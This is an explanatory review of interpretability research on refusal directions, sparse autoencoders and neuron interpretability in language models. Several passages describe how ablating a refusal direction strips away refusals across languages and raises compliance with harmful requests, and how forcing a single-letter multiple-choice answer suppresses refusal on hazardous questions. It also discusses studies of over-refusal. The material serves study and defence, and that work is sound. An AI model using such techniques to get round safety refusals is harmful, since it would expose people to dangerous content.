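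The directions clearly differ in the wording of the refusals they produce. Steering along a safety direction leads to warnings about harm or illegality, and steering along the direction for humanising requests leads to reminders that the model is not a person. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured this effect in Gemma 2 9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) contains. The directions for these two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. When the researchers added the harm direction while asking the model about itself, it still refused more than 80% of the questions, but words about danger and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the figure never exceeded 2.16.

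Steering along features for harmful content also made the model refuse to explain how to learn Spanish, which it called a "complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The experiments on wording used only ten prompts per condition, but at the highest strength all ten shifted in the same direction.

Over-refusal, such as refusing to translate a sentence because it mentions a crime, has a different geometry again. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats it as one category, but *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* divides it by task. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of many kinds of harmful requests shared one direction, while the over-refusal directions differed between tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. The average of the over-refusal directions had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests. As a result, removing the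 general refusal direction reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones, which makes it a poor remedy for over-refusal. An intervention fitted to each task removed the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the justified ones.

### How completely one direction controls refusal

The remaining claim, that one direction is enough to control refusal, allows for all of this. Its main difficulty is how complete the control is, and this depends partly on where the scale starts. The affine account of refusal that Marshall and colleagues propose addresses this by adding a constant. On the linear account, the amount of refusal in an activation x is

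α = (x · r) / (r · r)

and on the affine account it is

α = ((x − x₀) · r) / (r · r)

where x₀ is a reference point, for which they use the average activation on harmless requests. In the earlier example, r was (3, 4), the harmless average (1, 1) and the harmful average (4, 5). The linear formula gives the two averages values of 0.28 and 1.28. The affine formula gives them 0 and 1, so that zero corresponds to an ordinary harmless request.

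This account keeps the single direction and changes only the zero point. It also allows a direct test of whether that direction controls refusal. Plain steering adds the same amount to every activation, so a harmful and a harmless request still have different values of α. An affine edit can set both to the same value. If one direction fully controlled refusal, the model should then refuse both requests equally often.

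Marshall and colleagues applied the affine edit to ten models, and it came closer to this ideal than plain steering did. In Llama 3 8B, refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests were nearly equal, but only when the group set α somewhat below 0 or above 1. In some other models, no method they tried gave full control. The group suggests that the direction may be slightly wrong, or that ablation does not erase all the information about refusal. Either way, the component along r does not completely determine whether these models refuse.

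### Requests in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found that a direction computed from English prompts also controls refusal in other languages. They translated a set of harmful and harmless prompts into 13 of them, and ablating the English direction removed most refusals in every language in which the models normally refused reliably. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and the directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

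This universality has limits. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B with three languages with less training data. The Belarusian direction behaved much like the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions had no measurable effect even in their own languages, where the model answered most harmful requests to begin with. Ablating the Tajik direction did raise compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from about 24% to 72%, so Ivanova's conclusion that these two directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language is slightly too strong. They are plausibly weak because a difference in means can only recover a refusal signal that is present in the activations, and there was little of it in Bashkir and Tajik.

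When Ivanova added the English refusal direction to activations on harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik, the share that the model answered fell by about half. Later layers can evidently still respond to the direction in these languages, so the model seems to answer such requests because they do not activate the direction enough.

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from measurements in three models and 18 languages. For languages with moderately limited training data, linear probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the activations' component along the refusal direction was often too small to produce a refusal. For some of the languages with the least data, the probes' performance also fell towards chance. In those cases the model had not clearly represented the harm, and adjusting the refusal direction would not supply that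 information.

Ifebi and colleagues also fitted five-dimensional cones and found that only the first direction in each cone carried over well to other languages. The other four separated harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English, and sometimes ranked them in reverse. However, Ifebi and colleagues fitted their cones to recorded activations, whereas Wollschläger and colleagues used interventions. The result therefore does not show which directions would change refusal in each language, only which ones distinguish the requests.

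### Multiple-choice questions

The format of a question can suppress refusal even when its content stays the same. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied this with WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B usually refused some of the questions when they were open-ended, but almost never refused the same questions in multiple-choice form. This was mainly because of the instruction to reply with a single letter, not the list of options.

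In the open-ended version, activations on the questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In the multiple-choice version, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless requests. The refusal component may have been smaller, but cosine similarity also falls when an activation becomes longer in other directions, for instance because it now also encodes which letter to choose.

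An ablation provides more direct evidence that the two kinds of reply compete. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a word that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little, so the effect was specific to those ten heads. But it was small, and it did not appear in Qwen3 8B, where the geometric result was also weak. The behavioural finding matters more for evaluators, because it means that a multiple-choice score on hazardous topics measures a model's knowledge and is poor evidence of whether the model would refuse to explain it.

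### What remains of the single direction

The evidence supports only the claim that one direction is enough to control refusal, and only under certain conditions. Researchers have to compute the direction from prompts that cover the refusals they want to control, in a language in which the model refuses, and choose a sensible zero point. Even then, control is often incomplete. Controlling refusal this way also reveals little about when the model will refuse without intervention, because the same question can activate the direction in one format and hardly at all in another.

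Researchers still disagree about what mechanism produces this control. The Qatar group's results suggest a common core, with additional components that determine the style of the refusal. Khindkar and Povarova favour separate mechanisms for harmful requests and for questions about the model. Their main evidence is that ablating features for questions about the model had some effect by layer 9, while ablating features for harmful content had almost none until layer 20. But two separate detectors feeding into a shared final stage could also produce this difference. At layer 31, ablating the harm features affected both kinds of refusal, as expected if they share a final stage. To settle the question, researchers would need to identify the components that write to these directions and those that read from them.

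## How sparse autoencoders find features

To compute a difference in means, researchers must first choose a concept and sort their prompts by whether they involve it. If refusal depends partly on a concept that nobody has thought of, the method will miss it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, much simpler neural network that learns to rewrite a language model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature, which has a fixed direction and a strength that varies from token to token. Researchers don't need to sort prompts to train an SAE, and they try to work out what each feature represents only after training.

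### Encoding and decoding an activation

Researchers first run the language model on a large amount of ordinary text and record its activations at one point, such as the residual stream after a middle layer. The language model itself stays unchanged. The SAE then processes each recorded activation h in two steps:

encode: z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

decode: h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

For each feature, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the entries in h, adds a constant and, like a neuron, applies a non-linear function f (the simplest, ReLU, zeroes negative values). The result, z, lists the strength of every feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds everything up:

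h′ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here d₁ to d_M, the columns of W_dec, are the directions of the M features. Training adjusts the weights and constants until the reconstruction h′ is close to h even though z is sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

The dictionary size M is usually much larger than the number of entries in h because, under the superposition hypothesis, a full list of a model's concepts needs more directions than there are neurons. With a dictionary this large, the same activation can be written as infinitely many combinations of directions, so training favors sparse combinations, which use only a few.

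Some algorithms are more powerful than an SAE at separating overlapping concepts in a language model's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) preferred an SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity* partly because it is simple. Its encoder works much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the language model at separating these concepts. A stronger algorithm might recover information that the model itself could not use.

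### Why the sparsity penalty prefers one feature to two

Suppose the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the constants are zero. The activation (3, 4) can then be written with one feature or with two:

5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)

3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4)

Both reconstructions are perfect, so accuracy cannot decide between them. The original SAEs were therefore trained to minimise a loss with two terms:

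loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths, multiplied by a number λ that researchers choose. In the example the error is zero either way, but the penalty is 5λ with one feature and 3λ + 4λ = 7λ with two. A mixture of all three directions, at strengths 1.5, 2 and 2.5, has a penalty of 6λ. The single feature has the lowest loss.

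The same penalty also determines which directions end up in the dictionary. If many activations lie along (0.6, 0.8), an entry for that direction lowers the loss on each of them by about 2λ. If very few do, training will tend to use the entry for a more common direction. But the penalty only favors short descriptions, so the SAE could merge two concepts that often occur together into one feature, even if the language model computed them separately.

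### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

Researchers want only a small number of features to be active, and the L1 penalty is a substitute for counting them. Training makes small adjustments that lower the loss, but a count doesn't indicate which adjustments to make, because it stays constant until a feature switches on or off. The L1 penalty uses the sum of the features' strengths, which changes smoothly.

*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) explains two side effects of this substitute. First, an SAE could use longer directions to lower the penalty without becoming any sparser. For example, (6, 8) at strength 0.5 gives the same (3, 4) as (0.6, 0.8) at strength 5. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1. The second side effect is shrinkage, where the strengths come out too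 small. With λ = 1, using (0.6, 0.8) at its correct strength of 5 gives a loss of 5. At strength 4.5, the reconstruction is (2.7, 3.6), the squared error is 0.25 and the loss is 4.75, so training pushes the strength below its correct value.

Two later designs control the number of active features more directly. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder, so that its weighted sums for (3, 4) are 3, 4 and 5. All are positive, and keeping all three would give a reconstruction of (6, 8), twice the original. With k = 1, the SAE keeps only the 5 and reconstructs (3, 4) exactly. Because k fixes the number of active features, the loss doesn't need a penalty that pushes their strengths down. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) found that TopK reconstructed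 activations more accurately than L1 training at the same level of sparsity, and that its advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

A JumpReLU SAE instead learns a threshold for each feature. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it stay as they are, so thresholds of 4.5 would also leave only the 5. The loss directly penalises the number of active features, called L0. Because this number changes in jumps, training uses an approximate gradient. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU allows more active features on some tokens than on others, which seems sensible, since a comma probably involves fewer concepts than the last word of a complicated request. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU as a slight improvement over the alternatives. Both JumpReLU and TopK are currently in use.

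None of these losses measures how well the features explain the model, which is what researchers ultimately care about. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features could be perfectly accurate and sparse without explaining anything, by giving every activation its own dictionary entry.

### Naming features and scoring the names

The features of a trained SAE have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly and look for what those passages have in common. When there are thousands or millions of features, researchers use a language model to do this, and they need a way to check its answers.

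*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) scores features with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. GPT-4 reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. A language model then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means that the description is no help.

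Scores varied widely among the first five features in one of their dictionaries. A feature described as the number "5", with some weaker activity on names and nouns, scored 0.57, and one for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. Parts of personal names scored 0.33 and legal terms 0.19. A description about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11, slightly worse than an uninformative description would. On average, dictionary features scored well above individual neurons and random directions, but this advantage had almost disappeared by the model's last layer.

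A description can also score well despite being too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores well because it predicts activity wherever the feature is active, and the scoring puts too little weight on the other uses of "stop", where the feature is inactive. They expect the problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. McDougall and colleagues instead test a description by giving it to a model with a shuffled list of passages and asking the model to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

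A name based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may not describe the weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which is easy to check because the characters are recognisable. Only 0.13% of the tokens in their data were Arabic, but Arabic made up 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was 98% when the feature was strongly active and 25% when it was barely active. The feature also missed some Arabic text, including the common prefix "al-", where a different feature was active instead.

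Researchers often summarise a whole SAE by averaging the scores of its features, which can be badly misleading. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, of which 990 are each active on one token in 100,000 and have descriptions that score 0.9. The other ten are each active on half of all tokens and have descriptions that score 0.1. The plain average is 0.89. But about five features are active on a typical token, and nearly all of them have poor descriptions. Weighting each score by how often the feature is active gives an average of about 0.10.

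Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind give a more extreme example of this, an SAE in which most features each stand for one specific pair of tokens and a few uninterpretable features do all the useful reconstruction. They recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active. In their experiments, the plain average showed no clear pattern across different kinds of SAE, while the weighted average showed that scores mostly fell as more features were active at once. The concern is realistic because McDougall and colleagues also found that rarer features tend to score higher.

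### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. published their results within weeks of each other in autumn 2023, and both studied very small models. Cunningham et al. used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. In their main comparison, the dictionary had only twice as many features as the activations had entries.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic recorded 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on them. To test whether the Arabic feature affected the model's output, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at the highest value they had observed. The model then wrote Arabic text. This matters because the SAE had been trained only to reconstruct activations, with no information about how later parts of the model used them.

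In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. Many features were abstract. Some responded to the same idea in several languages, or in images as well as text, although the SAEs had learned from text alone.

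The best-known feature is for the Golden Gate Bridge. For a short time Anthropic let the public talk to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of the model with this feature turned up, which kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Almost all of the feature's strongest activations are on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name because most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge. Golden Gate Claude's behavior does not resolve this objection, because Anthropic set the feature to a very high strength, where the name fits best.

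A few weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens. They had also reduced the share of dead features, which are never active on a sample of 10 million tokens. In the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude, 65% of the features were dead, which left about 12 million working ones. The GPT-4 dictionary was about half the size, but only 7% of its features were dead, so it had about 15 million working ones.

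Both groups found that larger dictionaries and more computation reduced the training loss along a smooth, predictable curve. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries for their activations to be reconstructed equally accurately. To measure how the remaining error affects predictions, they replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with 10% as much computation.

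The same SAE scores 98.2% on another common measure, which compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero is so destructive that even a poor reconstruction scores well. The 10% figure is more informative, and it means that the SAE left out a great deal that GPT-4 was using.

Later dictionaries are not always larger. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment (2025)*, OpenAI's study of why narrow training on bad data can make a model misbehave much more widely, used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's base model. This dictionary was about an eighth the size of the one for GPT-4, but it was trained using more than three times as much text (136 billion tokens).

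### The open collections

Researchers outside the companies that own Claude and GPT-4 can't record those models' activations, so they depend on SAEs for open-weight models. Few can afford to train a full set. Citing this cost, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released *Gemma Scope*, which includes SAEs for every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Several larger collections have followed.

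Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs at three places in every layer, mostly with about 16,000 or 256,000 features, and dictionaries of about a million features at four layers of each model. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the project involved storing about 110 petabytes (110 million gigabytes) of data and training more than a trillion parameters, far more than all the Gemma 3 models have together.

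*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team that develops the Qwen models, covers seven models with up to 35 billion parameters. It provides 544 SAEs, two for each of the models' 272 layers. Each SAE has between 32,000 and 128,000 features, with either 50 or 100 active at a time. In one demonstration, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the features by how active they were during that reply, found one for Chinese text near the top and suppressed it, and the reply then stayed in English. In another, activating a feature for classical Chinese turned a modern story into a literary one. Both examples were selected, so they show that such interventions can work but not how often.

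Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which limits its use for research on refusal. He, Wang and colleagues (*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) therefore trained SAEs on the chat versions of three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of the two smaller models, they used one feature to steer towards refusal. Each SAE has about 16,000 or 65,000 features. They used 14 GPUs and 5 to 9 billion tokens of text per model, which a well-funded university group could afford. However, they had covered only the first nine layers of the largest model.

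Adapting existing SAEs to chat models may take less compute than training new ones. Smith and colleagues took SAEs they had already trained on general text and trained them a little further on conversations. In their tests, this worked about as well as starting again from scratch, and Gemma Scope 2 uses the same approach. SAEs still require far more compute than a difference in means.

### Transcoders

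An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Suppose an MLP layer receives an activation containing the concepts "explosives" and "asking for instructions", and adds "request for a weapon" to the residual stream. An SAE trained on the layer's output could list the new concept, but it would not show that the layer had derived it from the other two.

A transcoder is built like an SAE but has a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output:

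y′ = W_dec f(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(h) − y′‖² + a sparsity penalty

Each feature now has two directions, one that it reads from the input and one that it writes to the output. In the example, one transcoder feature could read the first two concepts and write the third. Researchers can then follow a computation from feature to feature. If they hold fixed how much each attention head reads from each token, a feature's direct effect on another feature in a later layer is its activation multiplied by a constant.

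McDougall and colleagues describe two extensions of transcoders. A skip transcoder adds a linear term, W_skip h, to handle the simple part of what an MLP layer does, such as rescaling or rotating its input, so that no features are needed for it. A cross-layer transcoder approximates the MLPs of many layers together, and each feature can contribute to the output of several layers. This helps when a model spreads one concept over several layers, because separate transcoders would each learn that concept again.

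In a test on one prompt, cross-layer transcoders needed fewer features than ordinary ones to account for the same share of the influence on the model's prediction. They also take much more compute, because their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Gemma Scope 2 includes them only for its two smallest models.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

SAEs can find features that nobody would think to test for with labelled prompts. The clearest example comes from the tiny one-layer model and involves Base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one feature for Base64 strings in the dictionary of 512 features and three in the dictionary of 4,096. One of the three responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings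 on which it was most active and found that they contained ordinary text, which the model was distinguishing from other encoded data.

SAEs can reveal concepts that researchers had not thought to look for, without labelled examples. They may miss some concepts, and researchers still have to check each feature's name and test whether the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues found features related to lying, deception and seeking power, and warned against reading too much into them. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, so such a feature is no evidence that the model lies.

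A commenter on the report by Smith and colleagues compares SAEs to clustering, a standard way of sorting unlabelled data into groups. Both are useful for a first look, but both can draw boundaries in odd places. Once researchers have a definite hypothesis, a method that uses labels will probably work better.

Another participant, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, attributes only about 35% of interpretability's value to unexpected discoveries. He sees more value in cases where researchers know which concept they are worried about but cannot obtain examples that isolate it. His example is a classifier that was meant to judge only people's profession but had learned to rely on their gender. Researchers could use SAE features to remove the influence of gender without any data labelled for it, though Marks concedes that a simple method based on deleting words also did well on that task.

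## Whether neurons or learned features are the model's real units

Sparse autoencoders can be a good way to search a model even if their features are only rough approximations. Researchers who use them to explain a model usually assume something stronger, that the features are the concepts the model itself computes with. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Most neurons are polysemantic, so they are poor units for explaining a model.
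2. They are polysemantic because of superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons.
3. An SAE undoes the superposition and recovers the separate concepts.
4. The features it finds are therefore the concepts the model uses.

The first two premises are about language models and the last two are about SAEs, so one pair can be wrong while the other is right. If most neurons have clear meanings, researchers have much less reason to train SAEs. If neurons mix concepts but SAEs separate them badly, researchers still need a good replacement for neurons.

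### The 2023 case against neurons

Other evidence besides the famous neuron for cats and cars supported the belief that neurons are polysemantic. In 2023, an OpenAI project automatically generated descriptions of a language model's neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Bricken and colleagues used a rubric to score neurons in their one-layer model out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

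These results support the first premise much better than the second. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition only one possible explanation. In the simplest alternative, a model has no more concepts than neurons, but the concepts do not line up with the neurons. The directions r = (0.6, 0.8) and s = (0.8, −0.6) from the earlier example illustrate this if their two entries are the values of two neurons. Both neurons respond to both concepts, so both look polysemantic. But there are only two concepts, and their directions are at right angles, so rotating the axes would separate them without a larger dictionary. The note also lists other possible explanations, including non-linear representations and models that compose their representations without having separate features.

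Some image models may be in this situation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. They are always at right angles to each other, so there cannot be more of them than there are neurons. AlexNet's neurons are therefore poor units, but this result does not show that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons.

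### The case for returning to neurons

Nick Cammarata helped write the 2020 essay that introduced the cat and car neuron, and later started OpenAI's project on describing neurons. In October 2026, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, he disowned much of the earlier conclusion. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that he and other researchers misread the early examples, and that most neurons in modern models are understandable. He calls the new essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

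The early examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share. The original example of superposition was a car feature that appeared to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to mean that the network stored the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure.

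He also retrained the model with architectural improvements that have since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated concepts together, the smallest versions should have had the most neurons that mixed unrelated concepts. This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1's hard-to-interpret neurons, but it may not carry over to language models, which have to represent far more than a set of image categories.

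For language models, Cammarata counts "poles" instead of neurons. Each sign of a neuron's value, positive or negative, is a pole, and the two poles of one neuron can respond to different things. The simple neuron described earlier can only have a positive value or zero, but in many current models a neuron's value can also be negative. The neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a non-linear function to get a gate, and multiplies the gate by the other sum. If the gate is 2 and the other sum is −3, the neuron's value is −6, and it subtracts its fixed pattern from the residual stream instead of adding it.

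In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand about 2–4%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 1.7% from 2023, because the models, the tools, the standard of judgement and the unit have all changed. If 90% of poles have one main job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and many of those would have two jobs in total. Cammarata says the number also depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

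He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron takes on functions related to its first one, and then functions related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think that the network had combined two unrelated functions. Other apparent mixtures come from the tools researchers use. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because researchers looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

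The account is plausible, but almost any two topics can be linked by a chain of associations, so a rater who accepts such chains will find few arbitrary neurons. Observing the neuron during training, as Cammarata did, guards against this by showing whether the intermediate steps occurred. Even if they did, a long chain may be as hard to guess as an arbitrary mixture when predicting what will activate the neuron in the finished model.

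### Goodfire's measurements

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) supplied the technical evidence. It studied a different Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

For each token, the Goodfire group kept the 320 neurons with the strongest activations out of the 4,096 in the chosen experts, and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from its few strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe. A description that fits only these activations is less of a problem if the weaker ones have little effect. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, and refusals make up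 a tiny share of such text, so pruning could damage refusal badly and hardly change the loss.

Tigges and colleagues next traced which neurons drive each neuron and which ones use its output. They then sorted each neuron's activations into "modes", so that the activations in a mode all play the same role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

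They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons and tested how useful these were. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy because random text rarely contains what a neuron responds to, such as a mention of Colorado, so a description that is too broad would still pass. A stricter test used the description to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the damage that the method could have undone. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is impressive evidence that the descriptions capture what the neurons respond to most.

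Other groups have reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and used them to trace circuits. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on both a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In both cases it outputs the name "John", though its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. An automated description of when the neuron is active had missed this shared output.

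In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, since a neuron could add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, so the storage was spread out. It was still readable because the neurons involved were generally related to that fact.

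### The objections

The most detailed reply so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by a group writing as inneratom-ai (2026). It measured how many neurons 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%, the tolerance Goodfire used. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in every family of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though by much less in some, such as a factor of 1.4 in Granite.

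For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons works out at about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 SAE features were active on an average token at the layer Anthropic studied. That SAE missed up to 35% of the variation in the activations, so a complete list of features would be longer. Still, a complete account of even one token in terms of neurons would be enormous, even if each neuron were easy to interpret. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller, so the number of neurons matters most to researchers who want to explain everything the model does.

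Goodfire's choice of model also made the result look somewhat better. The model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the pruning experiment left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss. Mixtures of experts may also have neurons that are unusually easy to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that activating few experts at a time pushes neurons towards single meanings, and inneratom-ai found in two other models that much of the apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. However, the audit behind Cammarata's 90% figure used a model without experts, and he says that the two kinds of model look roughly similar. None of these measurements tests the 90% figure itself, but inneratom-ai plans a labelling study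 that would.

Another concern is the text on which researchers test neurons. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability is supposed to help with behaviour that nobody anticipated, so success on familiar text is weak evidence. testingthewaters asks for results on gibberish, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts, and on jailbreaks and malicious prompts, and proposes checking whether an explanation of the model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt. This objection is serious for refusal because the interesting cases are unusual prompts, and a neuron with a single function on ordinary text could well behave differently on a prompt designed to confuse the model.

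*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports blunter criticism from when the essay first appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Potts's criticism is weaker now that the technical paper is out. Hilton's figure conflicts less with Cammarata's 90% than it seems to, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together.

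### Neurons and the residual stream

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, researchers still need directions, because the refusal direction lies in the residual stream, where there are no neurons to interpret and no axis is special. Many SAEs also work on the residual stream.

Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs compression much more. GPT-3, for example, has 384 MLP neurons for every entry in the residual stream, and all of them write to it. Overlapping directions also interfere with each other, and Linsefors thinks that interference everywhere would produce too much noise for the network to compute reliably. The work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. She adds that a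 Goodfire method for splitting a model's parameters into working parts found fewer parts in the MLPs than there are neurons, whereas she would expect more if there were superposition.

Results from small models support this argument about what a well-trained network should do. It may be wrong about large models, but it fits the evidence on both sides. If it is right, neurons are the natural units for what an MLP computes, and layers pass information to each other through overlapping directions. The second premise would then be false for neurons and true for the residual stream. Whether SAEs recover the right directions is a separate question.

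### Splitting and absorption

A larger SAE dictionary often splits a smaller dictionary's features into several, which researchers call feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues saw one Base64 feature become three. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their dictionary of 1 million features, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. If SAEs recovered a model's own concepts, a larger dictionary should instead keep the existing features and add the ones that the smaller dictionary had missed.

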